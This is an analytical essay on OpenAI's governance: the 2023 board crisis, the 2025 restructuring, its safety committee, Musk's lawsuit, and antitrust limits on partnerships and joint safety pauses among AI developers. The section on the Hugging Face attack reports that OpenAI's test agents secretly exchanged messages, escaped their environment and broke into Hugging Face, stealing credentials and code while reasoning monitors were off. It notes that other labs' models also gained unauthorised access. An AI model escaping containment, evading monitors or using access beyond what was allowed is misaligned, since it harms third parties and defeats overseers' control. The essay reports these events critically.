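Microsoft had the same kind of leverage over OpenAI when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. It had no director on the board and no vote on who ran the company, but OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's computers. Five days later, Altman had a deal to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The episode is the clearest test so far of whether a board that owes its loyalty to a mission can govern a developer that depends on investors' money.

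### Five days in November

The board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Any four members could dismiss the chief executive. Investors had no vote, and OpenAI had advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

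On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders used this power to fire Altman. In their statement they said little more than that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Sutskever later testified that he had sent the outsiders a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures and had not told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

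Microsoft heard about the dismissal shortly before the public did. Two days later, after talks about Altman's return failed, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone. The employees also had money at stake, since investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

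Reuters and The Information reported that the directors had meanwhile asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to replace Altman and perhaps merge the two companies, and that he declined. Testifying under oath for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever recalled a call with Anthropic's leaders that weekend. He said that he had been unhappy about the idea, that other directors were much more supportive, and that he thought practical obstacles on Anthropic's side had ended it.

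Armstrong and colleagues recommend, based on their model, having fewer developers in the race, and a merger would have removed one. But the directors had little to merge, because most of the staff were threatening to leave and the models ran on Microsoft's computers. Amodei would also have taken over those models while Amazon and Google were investing in his own company.

Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

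### What the directors could not command

Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal right to dismiss Altman, but nearly everything valuable about OpenAI could carry on without the board. The staff could have resigned and resumed much of their work at Microsoft, which had the computers and a licence to the technology. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that week that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them".

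According to the employees' letter, the directors had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That position is defensible for a nonprofit that thinks its own technology may be dangerous, but Microsoft's offer to hire the staff undermined it. Closing OpenAI would have moved the same people and much of the same research to Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them. If no large company had been ready to hire everyone at once, some of the staff would probably have stayed and others would have scattered, and the board could have held out longer.

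In 2023, OpenAI's employees were able to defeat the board, whose job was to restrain the chief executive, because they were free to leave. Brockman and Sutskever had earlier thought this freedom too weak to restrain Musk.

A less flattering explanation is that the directors handled Altman's dismissal badly. They gave the staff almost no reasons for it. Mira Murati, whom they made interim chief executive, sided with Altman. Her replacement, Emmett Shear, said publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that Altman's conduct did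 not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

The board's clumsiness explains much of its failure. If the directors had prepared their case, lined up a successor and spoken to Microsoft first, they might well have kept enough of the staff to survive. Toner has said they kept quiet because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them, but that was no reason to stay silent after they had dismissed him. If the board failed mainly because it was clumsy, the events of November 2023 are weaker evidence about mission-bound boards in general.

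Even so, a skilful board would have faced the same imbalance of power. When the directors of an ordinary company dismiss its chief executive, they can usually count on support from the shareholders who elected them. OpenAI's directors answered to humanity, so they had no comparable group of backers who could supply computing power or persuade the engineers to stay. The people who could do those things wanted Altman in charge and had a financial interest in OpenAI's growth.

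### Why OpenAI wanted a different structure

In late 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it restructured, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). SoftBank then promised $40 billion, and *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* reports that half of it depended on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the cap on investors' returns. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement, which put Microsoft in a strong position to negotiate new terms for itself.

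In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into an ordinary public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. To go ahead, the nonprofit had to convince the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, that it was not giving away what it held for the public. Both attorneys general supervise charities.

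The negotiations ended on 28 October 2025 with 20 concessions from OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee, compares the result with the original plan and with OpenAI's previous structure.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control by its board | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints all directors; must approve safety and security decisions |
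| Mission against profit | Mission comes first | Directors balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security; a balance elsewhere |
| Decisions about AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, then worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Oversight by the attorneys general | Over the whole business, through the nonprofit | Almost none | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 concessions |

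The public therefore got a much better deal than OpenAI first proposed, but a worse one than it had under the old structure. The largest loss may be the one in the third row. The old nonprofit could in principle have decided that humanity would be better off if OpenAI never sold its AGI. The new one can block a release on safety or security grounds, but has no general right to decide what AGI is used for.

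### Who can remove a director

The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, can dismiss directors of the business. Shareholders can also do so by a two-thirds vote, but without the Foundation they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use this power to remove any director who cared too much about the mission.

With the shareholdings of October 2025, that would have been hard. The Foundation held 26% of the shares, so if it voted against a removal, the other shareholders would have needed about 90% of their combined shares to pass it, and Microsoft, with roughly 27% of the company, could have blocked it alone. Investors also cannot choose the replacement, because the Foundation does.

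The overlap between the two boards is a more serious weakness. When the restructuring took effect, the computer scientist Zico Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's. If the others mostly think like company directors, the Foundation's rights protect them from investors such as Microsoft and do little for the mission. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights of this kind partly to block an unsolicited takeover bid from Musk. Voting rights that keep a large company from taking control also protect OpenAI's current managers.

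The attorneys general tried to make up for this by supervising the arrangement. Senior executives must be available to meet their offices at least quarterly, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before any change of control or change to its mission, and pay for the experts the attorneys general hire to examine such a change. It must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. Unlike the directors, state officials do not own shares in OpenAI or depend on it for computers, but they still rely on the information it gives them.

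The Foundation has its own reason to favour speed. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares only if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain points out that this could bias the nonprofit when caution would serve the public better.

### A committee that can delay a model

The most useful power to survive the restructuring belongs to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, Altman was one of the four directors who led it, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Kolter chairs the committee, and the agreement with the attorneys general requires its chair to sit only on the nonprofit's board.

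Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up models on other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that a mission-bound board can influence OpenAI's decisions. It also suggests why the 2023 board failed, since dismissing Altman forced everyone to choose a side, whereas postponing a model by some weeks gives the staff no reason to resign. But Kolter did not say how long the delays lasted or how much they hurt the company. The lack of pushback may mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything that would hurt the company much.

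Critics thought OpenAI's directors had also weakened the goal they were supposed to protect. In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, the nonprofit described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, released in November 2025, it said only that its mission was to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, argues that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety if neither mission mentions it.

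Gioino quotes OpenAI's answer that the words changed "to serve the same goal". This is a fair defence, because the new sentence closely follows OpenAI's 2018 Charter, so OpenAI did not invent it for investors. Gioino also writes that the nonprofit gave up 74% of its control, which confuses shares with the right to appoint directors. Still, the wording matters legally, because the directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety matters. A director who wanted to release a risky model could argue that humanity would benefit from having it sooner. The removal of the phrase about financial return has attracted less attention than the removal of "safely", though it shows more exactly what changed.

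### The Hugging Face attack

The new structure faced its first serious test in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Not For Private Gain (2026) reconstructed the events from OpenAI's technical report, outside investigations and press coverage.

About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. They stole credentials and copied private code. Agents had been using an internal message board since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's security staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed a server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. OpenAI did not realise that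 its own models were behind the attack until Hugging Face made the attack public. The monitors that read the models' written reasoning were not running on those tests.

Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided all this. Each decision, from how to supervise the tests to when to resume them, concerned safety and security, the one area where the nonprofit had kept full authority. It is unclear whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes. Its members are part-time, and the critics found no sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them, although it had hired people to make grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

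His remark is the critics' strongest evidence, because he has the most authority to say what the nonprofit is for. The attack is weaker evidence about governance. Models from Anthropic and Meta, which have quite different owners and boards, also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and a well-staffed committee might have missed the warning signs too. The attack does show how little a power over releases covers, since the models did their damage before OpenAI had released them. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, but it cannot use that authority if nobody tells it what is happening.

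OpenAI has responded mostly by changing its safeguards and its board. It said the committee would oversee the investigation, and in August it announced new safeguards and slowed some of its training while it put them in place. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He joined the committee and became the second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, about six weeks before the deadline the attorneys general had set. The Foundation said its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

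Christiano is hard to dismiss as a token appointment, because he knows the technical problems as well as almost anyone. But he has one vote on a board of eleven, and nine of the other members also sit on the board of the business, whose meetings he can only observe. He also still advises the US government on AI standards, so he has to stay out of any OpenAI matters there.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page published a year after the restructuring, calls his appointment the bare minimum. It also lists business dealings in which OpenAI's leaders had a personal interest. About two months after the agreement with the attorneys general, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares. Sutskever had wanted Cerebras's chips in 2017, so the deal may have had good technical reasons. Even so, it is awkward that D'Angelo, the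 only director to keep his seat through the 2023 crisis, owned shares in one of OpenAI's largest suppliers. The page adds that California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack, which could test whether the state will use the powers it negotiated.

### Musk takes the partnership to court

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission from outside. He had given the nonprofit $38 million, and in 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, later adding Microsoft. His main claims against OpenAI and its leaders were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He alleged that they had accepted his money for a particular charitable purpose, used it for another, and profited at the charity's expense. He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach through the $13 billion it invested between 2019 and 2023.

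The claim against Microsoft directly concerned whether a mission-driven developer can safely take an incumbent's money. Musk's lawyers argued that the nonprofit had become a "shell" after 2019, as staff and intellectual property moved to the business. They said the $10 billion deal of 2023 then led OpenAI to abandon open source and safety and enrich insiders instead. Musk wanted the defendants to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that he also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. A complete win would have undone most of what the partnership built and considerably benefited xAI.

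OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations came with no conditions and that he had supported a for-profit arm himself. They also said OpenAI had to restructure to keep up in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder. They were using the founders' original purpose to defend the partnership. Their argument is fair about the cost of computers, but it does not explain why the profits had to be uncapped, which had more to do with what investors would accept in 2024.

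The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks and made few of the participants look good. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Toner and McCauley described their decision to dismiss Altman, and that several witnesses called him dishonest. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Altman, referring to Musk, told the jury that the founders had not thought AGI should be "under the control of any one person, no matter how good their intents", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's side could reply that OpenAI's board had tried to limit Altman's own control in 2023.

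On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk had three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the conduct he complained of. By 2021 OpenAI had created its for-profit arm, taken Microsoft's first investment and licensed GPT-3 to it. The jurors did not have to decide whether there had been a binding promise or whether any of this broke it.

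The court did not settle the question of principle, but the result still matters to anyone who donates to a nonprofit like OpenAI. A nonprofit's mission usually changes in small steps. A donor who sues after the first step has little evidence, and one who waits until the change is obvious may miss the deadline to sue. Musk won nothing, but the attorneys general won 20 concessions because OpenAI needed their consent to restructure, which let them bargain before the change took effect.

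Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The appeal seems unlikely to succeed. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, explains that the time limit depended on a question of fact, and the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings, and a successful appeal would only give Musk the chance to argue the merits of his case.

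### The postponed share listing

The verdict removed one obstacle to OpenAI going public. On 8 June the company announced that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering, saying it expected the news to leak (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026). By September Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety," it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public."

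Altman defended the divided structure in the same interview, described in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). He said OpenAI had put up with it for years because it might need to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". That is a good argument for nonprofit control, but an odd one from Altman, whose company had proposed abolishing that control less than two years earlier. He also had other reasons to delay going public. Markets were unsettled, and SpaceX's shares had risen at first after its June listing, then fallen sharply.

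Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's right to appoint directors and the safety committee's contractual powers will survive a listing. The agreements already require the Foundation's written consent before OpenAI weakens its special shares, but nearly all the directors who would give that consent also run the business seeking to list. Even if those rights stayed the same, selling new shares in a listing could weaken the Foundation by shrinking its 26% stake. If the stake fell to 15%, the other shareholders would need about 78% of their votes to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, down from 90% in October 2025.

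## Competition law on partnerships and safety agreements

OpenAI designed the Foundation's special shares to keep investors from choosing the company's directors. But investors can also influence a developer through contracts, and competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union have examined whether the large AI partnerships give them such influence. The laws these authorities enforce also limit what rival developers may promise each other, so any plan for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down together has to take those laws into account.

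### What the FTC found in the contracts

The FTC studied the partnerships using its power to demand answers and documents from companies whether or not it suspects them of wrongdoing. The five companies in the partnerships supplied information until September 2024. FTC staff left much of the detail out of the published version to protect trade secrets, so readers often learn that "at least one" partnership had a certain term but not which one.

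In at least one partnership, the investor's executives could consult with or advise the developer, and at least one investor received advance notice of important decisions. One investor had some power over its developer's products. The developer could not release a new model through its own service before the model was available on the investor's cloud, and it could not attract customers to its own service by offering a substantially better model there.

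The spending commitments made these investments less risky than they looked. Anthropic promised in 2023 to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, the same amount Amazon first invested in the company. Amazon would get the money back as revenue and keep its stake, so its real cost would be supplying the computers. One investor noted internally that it had little to lose, because it could resell any capacity built for its partner or use it itself.

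The information that investors received may matter more for competition between developers than the money. One investor saw weekly revenue trends and customer numbers. One planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. Engineers from one company sometimes worked inside the other, and a company in the study called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One investor described its partnership as a bridge until its own model was competitive, so its partner was helping a future rival catch up.

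Staff thought other harms might follow too. An investor could keep scarce chips from other developers. In 2023, one cloud company wrote that it already could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Developers could also find it hard to change suppliers. OpenAI was apparently still moving its software to Azure 17 months after its first deal with Microsoft.

Ferguson (2025) voted to publish the study but, in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, told readers to skip the part about possible harms or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He pointed out that the staff had examined only three deals in under a year and had said themselves that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond their scope. This criticism is fair, because the study is strong evidence of what the contracts contained but only weak evidence that they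 hurt anyone. But Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair days later, also wrote that the agency had to make sure large technology companies did not control AI innovators to blunt the threat from them.

### How an investor gains influence without a merger

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal even if nobody buys a majority of a company. An investor has "material influence" if it can affect the company's commercial policy (its strategy and behaviour in the market), perhaps through a veto or because the company depends on it for supplies. It has de facto control if it can decide that policy. The CMA can act when an investor first gains material influence or moves from influence to control, if the company's UK sales or the two companies' combined market share is large enough.

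The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) includes an example of influence without a merger. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI wanted to collaborate with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and approached Microsoft to discuss it. The collaboration never happened, and the other company built a product using OpenAI's API. The published decision omits confidential details, so it is unclear whether Microsoft objected. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and compute, so it had good reason to worry about Microsoft's reaction.

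This influence had limits. Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make a deal with Apple, and OpenAI found other investors. The CMA also examined Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, which had prompted its investigation. It found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but that Microsoft had not acted alone and had not played a decisive part in choosing the new board.

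Both companies had reasons to slant their evidence. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft could not materially influence it. In September 2024, when OpenAI wanted to change the terms of the partnership, it described Microsoft's position over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence since 2019, but this admission carried little risk because it was too late for the CMA to review influence acquired that long ago, and only a later move to control could still count as a merger.

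In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it, partly because the two companies had loosened Microsoft's exclusivity that January. The CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership as a merger, though it stressed that the partnership might still raise competition concerns. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove, who said that Big Tech had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator. Critics noted that the decision came a day after the formal inquiry began, but this is weak evidence of political pressure because the CMA had been gathering information for more than a year.

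The more serious problem is that the law's timing can let an incumbent invest early and gain influence before regulators have much reason to look. In 2019 the CMA saw no reason to investigate, because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. By the time the partnership mattered, the deadline for doing so had passed.

Anthropic's deals left it more independent. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google, which had non-voting shares and no board seat, had no material influence over Anthropic. Google could consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but so could other investors whose interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic bought most of its compute from Amazon at the time, and its contacts with Google were mostly technical. Anthropic has since committed to buying far more from Google, so the CMA might reach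 a different conclusion about its dependence on Google today.

According to the CMA, Amazon obtained a right to hear first about any possible change of control at Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. Such a right could discourage other bidders, who would know that Amazon had a chance to beat their offers. The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's British business was too small to meet the other tests, according to The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*.

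Hiring people can also count as a merger. Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships* describes how Microsoft hired the core team of Inflection, Suleyman's start-up, and gained access to its intellectual property. The CMA treated this as an acquisition but cleared it because Inflection did little business in Britain. By the same reasoning, if OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft en masse in November 2023, the CMA might well have treated the move as a merger, since Microsoft already had a licence to the technology they would have worked on.

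The European Commission reached much the same position on Microsoft and OpenAI. In June 2024 its competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, but that the Commission was asking more questions about exclusivity.

None of these reviews blocked a partnership or ordered a change to its terms, but they may still have had some effect. Reuters reported that Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board to stave off antitrust scrutiny.

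### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Competition law is much stricter about agreements between rivals. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts judge such agreements under one of two rules. Under the per se rule, they normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output without considering any benefits. Under the rule of reason, which covers most other agreements, they weigh the benefits for competition against the harm.

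A joint pause looks like a restriction of output. If three developers agree to delay their next models by six months, their customers have to wait for better products, and none of the three risks losing those customers to the others in the meantime. A shared release threshold has the same legal problem if the companies agree not to sell any model that fails it.

Felstead applies this to a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the proposal, a developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models, until they had investigated the danger and put safeguards in place. The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause.

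| Arrangement | Risk under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause when a member's model fails | High, because courts may apply the per se rule |
| Each developer promises the same outside auditor that it will pause when told to | Uncertain |
| A law requires the pause | None |

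The auditor helps because the companies would no longer decide for themselves when to pause. They could ask a court to apply the rule of reason by comparing themselves to sports teams, which have to agree on rules before they can sell a game. But one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market, so the court might not accept the comparison.

A joint pause might be illegal even if a court judged it under the rule of reason. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that companies could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was unreasonable. The usual argument for a joint pause, that competition makes AI developers careless, is very close to the engineers'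 argument. Developers would do better to show that their agreement gives customers a better product.

OpenAI's assist clause raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing with another project on its own initiative, but it also promised to help that project and work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". Felstead concludes that such an agreement might count as an unlawful restriction of output. OpenAI's legal risk would therefore rise when it acted on the promise.

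Most day-to-day safety work is much less risky. Felstead thinks courts would probably allow developers to test each other's models, share accident reports and build models together for safety research. None of this requires anyone to sell less. The danger is that developers might also share commercially sensitive information, such as prices and release dates. A report that a model helped a tester design a weapon can leave out these details. Access to an unreleased model is harder to handle, because a rival can learn from it what the developer is about to sell.

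A good motive does not make other kinds of agreement legal. If developers agreed on a minimum price for their safest models to fund research, they would be fixing prices. If one developer agreed to serve only businesses and another only consumers so that neither had to rush, they would be dividing the market.

The European Union exempts some joint research from its ban on agreements that restrict competition. According to the 2023 regulation, quoted by Felstead, such work is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". For competitors, however, the exemption generally applies only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, and it does not cover agreements to limit output. It is therefore poorly suited to a pause among the leading developers, who would have to show that their particular agreement deserved an exception.

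### Proposals to protect safety work

Companies may avoid even lawful cooperation if they are unsure how regulators will see it. Anthropic told the US government in 2024 that guidance on safety coordination would reduce this uncertainty. That December the FTC and the Justice Department instead withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000.

Felstead suggests that the agencies write new guidelines that explicitly protect AI safety research. The old guidelines had "safety zones" for collaborations that were very unlikely to do harm, such as those whose members had a combined market share of no more than 20%. Joint research could also qualify if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Neither test would help much at the frontier, where a useful agreement would have to include most of the leading companies.

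Developers can already ask the Justice Department to review a plan. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue or that it will, or it may decline to say. Felstead suspects that developers have not asked because they fear drawing attention to themselves and getting no answer. The department can still sue later even if it sends a favourable letter, and customers can sue despite a letter or guidelines.

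Congress could offer firmer protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research carried out under a contract by the rule of reason. Partners who notify the government can also limit their damages to the actual harm, rather than the three times the harm that a company normally pays when it loses an antitrust case. The Act covers much joint testing, but not restrictions on what the partners sell. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.

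The alternative is a full exemption for a narrower activity. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for serious risks from frontier models. Felstead favours this draft. It would protect warnings between companies, which are most useful when they arrive quickly. But it also covers "assistance" in reducing a risk, and companies might try to stretch that word to include a pause. The institute therefore proposes letting the government ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect.

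### The worry about a cartel

The argument became much more heated in the second half of 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill in July with a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about threats. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to pass an exemption as part of a defense bill. On 12 September, Amodei wrote in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that coordinating the speed of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

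Both remarks soon appeared in a lawsuit. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI down. The consumers claim that a slowdown could harm people who pay for AI subscriptions, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

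The consumers built their complaint from the companies' public statements, which is a weakness because courts require evidence of an agreement. Rivals do not break the law merely by watching each other and making similar choices. Amodei's remark that a waiver was necessary suggests he thought the companies could not yet lawfully agree. Altman may have meant that OpenAI would act alone, although the consumers can read his words as a promise to go ahead with the others. Even a weak case could make executives more reluctant to discuss safety in public, where outsiders can check what they say.

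Companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose a structure for safety talks until the government takes charge.

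Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could be very profitable. Developers spend enormous sums on training to keep up with each other. If they all paused, they could save much of that money while customers kept paying for existing models. But in Gan's model, companies also gain from slowing down together because it makes a catastrophe less likely. An outsider who learns only that the leading companies want to slow down therefore cannot tell whether their motive is safety or profit.

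If a slowdown bound only the leading companies, smaller ones would at least have time to catch up. It would work better as a cartel if the leaders could also slow their smaller rivals, for instance through safety rules that only rich companies could afford to follow. This is why critics object to combining an exemption from competition law with new regulation. The terms of an agreement would be better evidence of its purpose than the companies' speeches. A pause meant for safety needs a stated danger, an outside tester and a way to end, but no discussion of prices or customers.

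Some lawyers think companies are asking for more than they need. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included debate over whether current law was enough or the agencies had to clarify it. Miller's view is persuasive for testing and warnings, but the per se rule and the engineers' case make it much harder to rely on current law for a binding pause among the leading developers.

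If the government ordered the pause, the companies would not need an exemption, and developers who had refused to join would have to stop too. But legislation might take years. Felstead mentions a possible shortcut in the Defense Production Act, which lets the president arrange voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. The Act also gives those who carry out the agreements a legal defence against antitrust claims. The companies would have to trust the White House to set fair terms, and Anthropic might reasonably hesitate after its dispute with the Pentagon.

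## Safety cooperation between rival developers, 2018 to 2026

Competition law leaves developers a fair amount of room to help each other with safety, but since 2018 they have promised more help than they have given. The largest promise is the assist clause in OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI wrote that it was worried about the last stage of AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a "better-than-even chance of success" within two years.

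The clause fitted OpenAI's view of itself at the time. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it would try to build AGI directly, but would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman making the same point: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the clause and the cap on investors' returns as two ways the company's structure gave it good incentives. OpenAI has since removed the cap.

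OpenAI did not say who would judge whether a rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious, or whose estimate of the rival's chances would count. Presumably OpenAI would decide both itself, at the moment when it had the most to lose by stepping aside.

The example trigger is also hard to apply to a close race, which is the situation OpenAI was worried about. Suppose three developers, including OpenAI, each have a 30% chance of being the first to build AGI within two years. AGI is then 90% likely to arrive in that time, but no project has a better-than-even chance of getting there first, so OpenAI could carry on racing. If "success" means building AGI, whether first or not, all three might pass 50% together. OpenAI would then have to choose which rival to assist, or decide that neither was ahead of it.

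### Whether the promise still stands

Early in 2026, critics argued that the clause's trigger had been met. They pointed out that OpenAI's own leaders expected AGI within a few years, and that models from Anthropic and Google had overtaken OpenAI's in some public rankings. The forecasts supported their case, since OpenAI could not easily say that AGI was too far off for the clause to matter. The rankings were weaker evidence, because a model can be slightly better at answering questions without its developer being closer to AGI. OpenAI had also never said that it considered either rival value-aligned.

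In *Our principles*, a new statement OpenAI published on 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) wrote that power could be held by a few companies controlling superintelligence or "in a decentralized way by people", and that OpenAI wanted the second. He did not mention assisting a rival, but he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. That could mean a joint slowdown after which OpenAI would still be competing, whereas under the Charter it would have stopped competing.

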